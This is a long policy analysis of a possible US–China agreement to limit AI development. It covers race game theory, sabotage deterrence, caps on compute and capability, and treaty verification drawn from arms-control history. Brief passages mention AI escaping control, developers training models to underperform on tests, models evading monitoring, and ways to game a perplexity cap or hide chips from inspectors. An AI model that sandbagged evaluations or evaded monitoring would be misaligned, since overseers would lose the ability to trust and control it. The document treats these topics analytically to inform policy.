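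Jervis also asks how much a state would suffer if it cooperated and its rival cheated. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. During the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a safety margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters predicted a near-certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. The United States has a similar margin in compute today, with about seven times as much as China, though its lead in models is much thinner. The compute margin gives Washington time to discover a broken agreement and respond, which makes an agreement less risky for the leader than for the follower.

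States can reduce the risk further by splitting a large bargain into small ones. If each government accepts a limit for a few months at a time, neither gains much by cheating once, and each can watch what the other does before renewing.

Officials can also make a race look inevitable by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and recommended building. It left out the case where neither did. American officials who ask only whether China or the United States will get to superintelligence first make the same mistake, because they leave out the option that neither builds it (the top left cell of the table).

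Jervis also warned against the opposite mistake. A government that excuses every hostile step as a response to fear may fail to recognize a rival that really wants to dominate. British leaders in the 1930s knew how mutual fear had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

### What happens when rivals know more about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

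A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, so teams have less reason to skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three cases. Putting two teams, a *μ* of 2 and an enmity of 1 into their formulas gives these results:

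| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent |

More information makes the race more dangerous here because teams can see when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or endanger a victory it was going to have anyway. Two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut would decide the winner, so each tries to cut more than the other. But when there is little to gain from skill and enmity is low, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own.

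Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Halving it to 0.5 cuts the risk in the last row from 42 to 23 percent. Adding teams usually increases the risk, so a race between two countries with one developer each would probably be safer than the present one, in which several companies also compete inside each country.

The teams in this game choose once and cannot make agreements, so it leaves out the use of inspections to check whether each side is keeping an agreement. The information result therefore doesn't show that inspections would be harmful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a developer at full speed, and disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies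 but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, developers always race when the danger is low. When it is high, it is no longer stable for everyone to race, because even a leader facing a determined racer gains by slowing down for a while. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the stag hunt above. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In one example, a developer's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is constant and safety research moves at half a developer's full speed, pacing can be sustained only when the disaster rate is at least 0.5. If safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed, that threshold falls to 0.1. Governments can therefore make restraint more attractive by paying for safety research, without asking anything of each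 other.

Secrecy has the opposite effect from the one it had in the older game, because the longer a developer can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to break an agreement. If it can hide its progress for six months while safety research moves at half speed, it can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

Both results can be right. Without an agreement, knowing that a rival is close behind tempts a developer to cut corners. Once there is an agreement, it helps if developers know when a rival has sped up, because they can then respond, which protects the agreement. Two governments that wanted to share information about their AI would do better to agree on limits first, or at the same time.

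Other recent work supports the point about perceived danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal countries choosing between normal development and faster development with less attention to risk. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games and likewise finds that adding shared, accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

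These games assume that players calculate well, but real players may not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with frontier AI models in a game expected to last nine rounds. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. The AI models played more extreme strategies than the people, whose choices varied more. The risk in this game falls only on the company that takes it, so the experiment is weak evidence about a disaster that would strike both sides.

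### Would the first to arrive win for good?

The advantage of being first strongly affects the outcomes of all these games, and Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on that advantage being enormous and permanent. The best reason to believe this is that AI can help build better AI, so a leader's progress could help it make further progress.

Suppose one country leads by three months, and automated research then makes progress ten times as fast. The leader enters the fast period three months before its rival, and in that time it makes as much progress as it would previously have made in thirty months. When the rival enters the fast period, it is still three months behind, but the gap between the two countries' AI is ten times as large. If the leader also has more chips, it can run more automated researchers and widen the gap further.

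A lead in AI would be decisive only if the leader could use it before the rival caught up. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power in an extremely rapid leap and could defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. If progress were gradual, rivals would notice and build their own systems, and some of the benefits would spread across borders anyway.

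Imitation makes a lasting lead less likely. China's best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American ones, even though China has much less compute. A rival can also steal a finished model. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union despite extreme secrecy. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years but did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

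Slow adoption limits the advantage too. A better model can find flaws in software within hours, so a lead in hacking could matter almost at once. But to threaten a nuclear arsenal, a state would probably have to find submarines, shoot down missiles or break into isolated command systems. Most of that takes new equipment. Factories can't work ten times as fast just because researchers do, so three months is very little time to build it.

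A permanent win is still possible. Progress could speed up by much more than ten times, or a country could use a short lead in hacking to cripple its rival's AI projects and extend its lead. But a government that justifies a dangerous race by the prospect of lasting power should be able to explain how a lead of a few months would produce it, and American officials have mostly just asserted that it would.

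### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage over all others. They argue that this is a reason not to race, because a country would have to survive three dangers to benefit from winning.

The first is war. If Beijing believed that an American project would soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, it might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because preventing China from spying on the project, copying the work and keeping up gives it more reason to attack. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

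A country that avoided war could still lose control of its own AI, because a superintelligence strong enough to overwhelm any military could also overwhelm the country that built it. Only a very fast leap in capability would give a decisive advantage, and such a leap would leave the least time to develop and test ways to control the system.

Even if the AI obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. They could stage a coup far more easily than anyone can today. An American government that raced to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy at home.

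War games provide some evidence for the first danger. Katzke and Futerman cite one that simulated a race to radically transformative AI, in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe RAND exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants through an acute crisis that also marks a step towards transformative AI. Such games can help show how people might reason under pressure, but they can't show how likely a war is, because their designers choose the crisis.

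Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, both countries get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the other side cooperates is above one in nine, compared with three in eight in the example at the start of this section. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" is correct for these payoffs, but officials who feared China more than a disaster would assign different payoffs.

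They also give an example in which racing is the better choice. In it, Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if America doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and that this would be just as bad. A government that cared only about national survival would take the 10 percent risk. An agreement would change its mind only by bringing the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent, which is demanding but doesn't require certainty.

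Abraham and colleagues reach a less hopeful conclusion because they don't assume that the dangers outweigh the prize. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until the countries share an understanding of the global risks and build ways to coordinate. There is some evidence of rising concern. Roussel and colleagues point to Britain's 2023 safety summit, where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks, and to the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite Biden's order on AI safety, but Trump has since revoked it, so official concern can also fall.

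The argument also has little bearing on a race for ordinary advantages. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. When countries compete for better factories or more customers for their chips, neither can gain a decisive advantage. Much of the current competition is of this kind, and a limit on the most dangerous training runs would not affect most of it.

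### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might hold back even without an agreement if each threatened to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the idea: no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance, and it would probably threaten to sabotage the project first.

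The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could secretly disrupt a training run, or physically damage the data centre or its power supply. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, traces the proposal to the belief that the first country with superintelligence could overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. A state that believed this would have a strong reason to act early.

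The threat could change the payoffs in the earlier example. With a 2 percent chance of disaster, a lone builder gets 3.6 and has no reason to limit. If its rival had a 40 percent chance of carrying out sabotage that cost the builder 2, building alone would be worth

$$3.6 - 0.4 \times 2 = 2.8$$

That is less than the 3 from mutual limits, so limits would be stable even between governments that thought a disaster unlikely. MAIM's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on goodwill or a shared fear of AI.

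Critics doubt the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. A cyberattack might spoil one training run, but the developer could repair the damage and start again. The United States also has most of the world's AI compute, spread over many sites, so China would have to hit many of those sites.

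A state also has to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are running existing models for customers or training a far more capable one. A state might therefore strike too late, or attack an ordinary project by mistake.

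In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence a promising alternative to racing but warn that it could lead to war. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. They also doubt that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while.

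Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence is still the best option, and that measures to make it more stable can reduce the dangers. They are probably right that a frightened superpower would consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, while under MAIM it threatens to strike first to prevent a development that outsiders can barely observe. Two governments that relied on MAIM would need to agree on which projects were too dangerous and how to recognise them, which is much of what they would have to negotiate to set a limit.

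A country can also make itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize resilience and ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. In the stag hunt above, a country that limits while its rival builds gets -1. If better defences raised that above -0.4, limiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A country can build these defences without a treaty, and they also make a treaty safer to sign.

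### What can a leader do with its lead?

A country that is ahead can pause for the length of its lead without falling behind. American developers could pause for about three months if China's pace stays the same.

They could also keep working but devote a share of their training compute to safety research. If progress depends on training compute, which grows about fivefold a year, giving up a share *x* sets a developer back once, by

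$$\frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)}{\ln 5} \text{ years}$$

Moving a fifth of training compute to safety research would set the US back about seven weeks, and moving a third would set it back three months. The US could therefore move a third permanently by using up its whole lead. The delay wouldn't grow afterwards, because the remaining two-thirds would keep growing as fast as before. A pause, by contrast, gives outsiders time to test a model, which extra chips can't always replace.

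How much a lead improves safety also depends on how much the rivals fear each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, when every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI works safely 30 percent of the time. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles that to 60 percent. A less hostile follower would rather let a careful leader win than risk a disaster by overtaking it, so the leader can be more careful.

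The obvious objection is that the follower may speed up when the leader slows down. In Roussel and colleagues' game, each country either races or pauses, and a country that pauses slows down but stays in the contest. If the winner has raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty. It shows how bad losing control of AI must be for each outcome to occur, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

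| Outcome | Evenly matched countries | Leader with an 88 percent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Each copies the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

In the third row, the follower has a good reason to race. Its chance of arriving first is only 12 percent if both countries pause, but 38 percent if only the leader does. The leader still pauses because it keeps a 62 percent chance of winning and fears a catastrophe more than defeat. A clear lead also makes a mutual pause easier to reach, because the pause becomes the only stable outcome at a cost of 3.6 instead of 8.9. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Readers can check the formulas, though, and the researchers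 note that the countries in their model choose only once.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can change course, and a follower that speeds up isn't always a threat. In the pacing outcome, the follower races until it catches up, and then both slow to the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safe future. If the follower keeps racing instead, the leader is worse off for having slowed down until the follower caught up, but in their example only by about 1.5 percent compared with racing from the start. However, a leader won't wait if safety research is far behind its own progress, so the chance to use a lead to improve safety can disappear.

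An American pause of a few weeks is unlikely to hand China the lead. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they might not be able to speed up much. They could move some chips from serving users to training, but that would disrupt AI adoption, which seems to be Beijing's priority. They also learn from American models, so they would probably slow down as they caught up and had less to copy. Washington could use the pause to see whether Beijing responds. A pause longer than the American lead would be much riskier without an agreement.

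## Could each side check that the other was keeping to a limit?

An agreed limit has to cap something the other side can measure. Governments could cap the number of chips a country owns, the size of its data centres, the compute used in a single training run, or a model's capabilities.

| What the limit caps | What the other side has to observe | Obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Every chip that leaves a factory, and where it is now | Keep chips off the books |
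| Data centre size | Buildings, cooling equipment and power supply | Use many small sites, or disguise a large one |
| Compute per training run | What the chips are calculating, and for how long | Declare a training run as work for customers |
| Model capability | The model itself, under test | Hide the model, or make it look weaker than it is |

Chips and buildings are the easiest of these to count, but counting them is a poor measure of danger, since the same chips can serve hospitals or train a frontier model. Capability is closest to what people fear, but it is the hardest to check because a model is a file, which satellites can't see.

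### Limits on what a model can do

The industry's newest proposal would cap AI capability. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

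They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward eight days earlier. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. To test it, an examiner takes text the model has never seen and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. Averaging the logarithms gives the model's loss, *L*, and perplexity follows from that:

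$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that always gives the correct next fragment of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain number. Perplexity is calculated from loss, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss still tracks progress although many benchmarks have become obsolete.

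Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. The Chinese technology desk 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

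Kaplan also thinks developers could easily raise a model's perplexity without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing Z, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version is easy to construct. Suppose one fragment makes up 1 percent of the test text, and a developer trains its model to give that fragment a probability of one in a million instead of one in four. The loss rises by 0.01 × ln(250,000), or about 0.12, which raises perplexity by 13 percent.

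Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are better guides to danger than perplexity, but they are harder for a suspicious foreign government to measure, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test and can understate how much of its research is done by AI.

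Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as a start, provided a third party judges compliance and technical auditors can read the training code and data. They worry more about what they call overhang. Developers under a cap would keep discovering better methods without using them, and anyone who broke the agreement or stole the methods could catch up very quickly.

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. American companies could settle these questions among themselves or leave them to Congress. Washington and Beijing would face a further problem, because an examiner can only test the models a developer admits to having. A government that wants to be sure there are no others has to look for the chips that could have trained them.

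### Limits on the size of a training run

The most detailed draft treaty caps training compute. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would:

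- ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations;
- approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>;
- allow more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place only if the facility is monitored;
- restrict research on better algorithms that would lead towards superintelligence.

The proposed maximum is far below the current frontier. Even Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took about ten times as many operations. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore not have restricted most of those models.

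McCandlish's figure also shows how much equipment a cheater would need. At half their rated speed, the number of H100s that can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{(1.979 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.5 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds})} \approx 13{,}000$$

If those chips were as efficient as the ones in Colossus 2, they and their servers would draw about 11 megawatts. With chips like those at Huawei's Horinger campus, the same compute would take 27 megawatts. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs only 130 H100s and between 0.1 and 0.3 megawatts, which a small office building could supply. The sixteen-chip rule makes sense because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

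### How inspectors would look for a violation

The fullest account of the methods is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who interviewed 18 experts in fields such as hardware, computer security and international relations. In their scheme each country declares its large stocks of AI chips and what it uses them for. The other side then has to answer four questions:

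- Did the chips really do the declared work?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do something else?
- Does anyone have AI chips that they haven't declared?

A competent cheater will pick whichever question the inspectors answer worst, so being very good at three of them doesn't help much.

Satellite images mainly help find undeclared chips. Analysts look for new buildings with heavy power lines and an unusual amount of cooling equipment, which is what most clearly distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Infrared images then show whether the site is giving off heat. Analysts have already used satellite images to count cooling units at Horinger, though the top of the resulting estimate was four times the bottom. Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that detection becomes intractable as the size threshold falls, because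 there are more candidate buildings and they look more ordinary. It cites Epoch AI data from 2025 that placed only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at known sites. Epoch AI's list has since grown to cover about 46 percent of the world's AI compute. Baker and colleagues treat satellites as a supplement to other methods, partly because a determined state could build underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether others could detect underwater sites, a question it says earlier work had not seriously investigated.

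Inspectors can use power records to estimate the most computing a known site could do. They work out how much electricity the declared chips should use and compare it with the meter. Much higher use than expected suggests extra chips, and a large unexplained load elsewhere gives inspectors another site to visit. Utilities already keep these records. But many other activities use power, a data centre can run on its own gas turbines, and a state-owned grid company could supply false readings.

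A chip register would follow the hardware from the factory. Each chip gets an identity that is hard to fake, and its owner reports every sale and move until somebody destroys it. Inspectors then visit a random sample to see whether the chips are where the register puts them. The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a country registers 10 million chips and has secretly moved 13,000 of them. If inspectors check 2,300 chips, the chance that they find at least one missing is

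$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{13{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{2300} \approx 95 \text{ percent}$$

The host could move chips around ahead of the inspectors, so Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. None of this needs new science, but chipmakers and host governments would have to cooperate.

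A register shows where chips are, not what they are doing. For that, Baker and colleagues describe devices in three places:

- **Inside the chip.** A security feature lets the chip run only approved system software, which signs a record of each job. This would give the most exact account. Nvidia and Huawei have announced or built versions of the necessary features, but a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020.
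- **On the cables.** Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors check whether it fits the declared job. The best versions would require new designs for the hardware around the chips.
- **On the power supply.** Sensors estimate how much calculation the chips did. The inspectors then rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust. If the results match but the declared jobs account for only part of the calculation, the chips did something else as well.

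Finally, inspectors can rely on staff, who could report violations to them in private, sit for interviews or talk to foreign spies. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, so hiding a project on this scale would require many people to keep quiet. That number could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

| Method | Is it ready? |
|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Yes, for large sites |
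| Power records | Yes, if the host shares honest ones |
| Chip register and escorted inspections | The techniques exist, but the register has to be built |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, espionage | Yes, though nobody knows how well they would work |
| Power sensors and rerun samples | No, several technical problems remain |
| Network taps | No, and the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in chips | Early versions exist, but experts expect them to be hackable |

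Baker and colleagues do not put a date on the last three. On-chip security depends on how quickly data centres replace the chips they already have, because engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and taps could be added to existing machines, but inspectors might need one for every chip. Very little money has gone into the problem. One fund granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on such devices, and in 2025 another donor announced between $2 million and $10 million for a wider set of hardware.

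### What could defeat the checks

A register works best for chips that don't exist yet. *How to Catch a GPU* observes that if the register captures every new chip, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 100 clusters of 13,000. If China declared a total that American analysts thought too low, neither side could easily prove its case. An amnesty for smuggled chips would give Beijing a reason to declare them. Unless the agreement also froze chip production, the hidden stock would matter less over time. With the world's compute growing 2.6-fold a year, 660,000 unregistered H100-equivalents would fall from 3 percent of the total to less than half a percent in two years.

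A cheater could divide a training run among many sites. Splitting 13,000 chips among 100 sites would put only 130 at each, too few for satellites to detect. The sites would have to exchange data over long distances, which slows training, but developers are getting better at training this way. Spot checks against a register would still work, because inspectors could find that a chip was missing without knowing where it had gone. To stay under the draft treaty's sixteen-chip rule, the cheater would need more than 800 sites, and more sites would mean more people who knew about the run.

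Efficiency gains are a worse problem because they weaken every limit on hardware. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 13,000 chips today would take about 1,400 in two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure of intelligence because efficiency gains already matter so much. Baker and colleagues concede that no fixed cap can hold indefinitely, but they think verification can cover the most advanced models long enough for others to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues would try to stop the gains by restricting research, but that is probably the hardest part of their treaty to check, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips and need none to think of them.

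A government that runs a secret project can order chip designers, factories, cloud companies and the grid operator to give the same false account. Because of this risk, Baker and colleagues want several verification methods that don't depend on each other. Foreign intelligence services would be essential. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than on its own. Inspectors would also need some access to military bases.

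Inspections can, in principle, protect secrets. In one arrangement, the inspectors supply and guard a small set of computers, while the host controls the room around it, searches everyone who leaves and blocks radio signals. The computers run the inspectors' test on the host's model and report only a pass or a fail. Lists of who owns which chips are less sensitive than the models, and Baker and colleagues note that similar technology could protect the lists too. A register that showed inspectors only the serial numbers in their sample would expose far fewer of China's smuggling routes than a full inventory. Even so, Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty.

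### Missile silos and germ laboratories

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limited their defences against missiles. Neither let inspectors in. They relied on "national technical means", mostly satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count silos but not missiles in a warehouse. The agreement did not limit warheads, though, and both countries expanded their arsenals by putting several on each missile. A cap on data centre size would have the same weakness, since better chips and algorithms allow a building of the same size to do more.

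In 1983 American analysts used satellites to find a huge early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. This was a serious violation of the treaty on missile defences, which did not allow such a radar so deep inside the country. The Soviet Union said that it was for tracking spacecraft and admitted the breach only in 1989. But the radar never went into service, so the detection still came early enough to matter.

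Satellites could not keep track of missiles on trucks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles and bases and destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what came out of the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Factory inspections suit AI chips because so few plants make them. Most of those plants are in Taiwan, however, where the presence of Chinese inspectors would itself be a political problem.

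The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections. A country with a complaint could take it to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then expanded its weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the laboratory. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Russia acknowledged it in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

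Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, many times more than are credited on any AI model. This is a reason to doubt that insiders alone would expose a secret AI project within months. The comparison is a little unfair to Baker and colleagues, because they want inspectors to meet staff regularly and in person, and Soviet scientists could never have had such meetings.

Whether checking a limit on AI is more like checking one on missiles or on biological weapons depends on the size of the project. A data centre with 100,000 chips is large, hot and expensive, takes a long time to build and relies on a few suppliers, much like a missile force. A cluster of 130 chips is more like a biological laboratory. It fits in an ordinary building, and the same equipment can do permitted and forbidden work, just as a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. As AI becomes more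 efficient, the same work needs fewer chips, so checking a limit steadily becomes more like inspecting laboratories.

### How large a violation, and how soon?

Nobody has tested these methods against a state that was trying to cheat, so any answer is rough. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to thousands of chips working for several months.

The violations that would matter most are also the easiest to see. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a cheater who wanted to get about a year ahead of a frontier frozen at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need five times as many chips, or 65,000 H100-equivalents. They would draw 55 to 137 megawatts, not far below what Horinger uses now. If the chips were in one place, satellites would probably spot the site during construction, before training began. Proving what it was for could take much longer, and the other government would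 have to decide what to do in the meantime. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with questions, then moving to closer inspections, a temporary shutdown of the site and partial penalties.

A secret training run at today's frontier, with 13,000 chips, would be much harder to find from space. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 labelled data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so one more would not stand out. If the chips came from the register, quarterly spot checks would probably reveal within about three months that they were missing, but the run might be over by then. Monthly checks would leave time to stop it. If the chips had been smuggled and never declared, the other side would depend on spies, informants and luck.

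Today's verification methods offer little assurance below about a thousand chips. A treaty with a limit as low as 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need secure devices in or around most of the world's AI chips, or well-placed informants. The Soviet case suggests that informants can take more than a decade to expose a violation.

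## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Since 2024, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. None of these commitments would need inspectors. They have not agreed to limit the size or capability of any model.

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. Each side described how it saw the risks. The Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

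Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another official dialogue (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). If the compute used to train frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs grew about fortyfold in that time.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But they probably gave up little by agreeing, because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge in 2022, and there is no sign that Beijing wanted to let a machine make the decision.

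The two leaders did not assign anyone to carry out the pledge or check compliance. They also did not specify how much AI may do before a human decides. A model could track incoming missiles, assess whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to approve it. A human would still control the decision, even though the model had shaped most of it.

### The Washington texts, line by line

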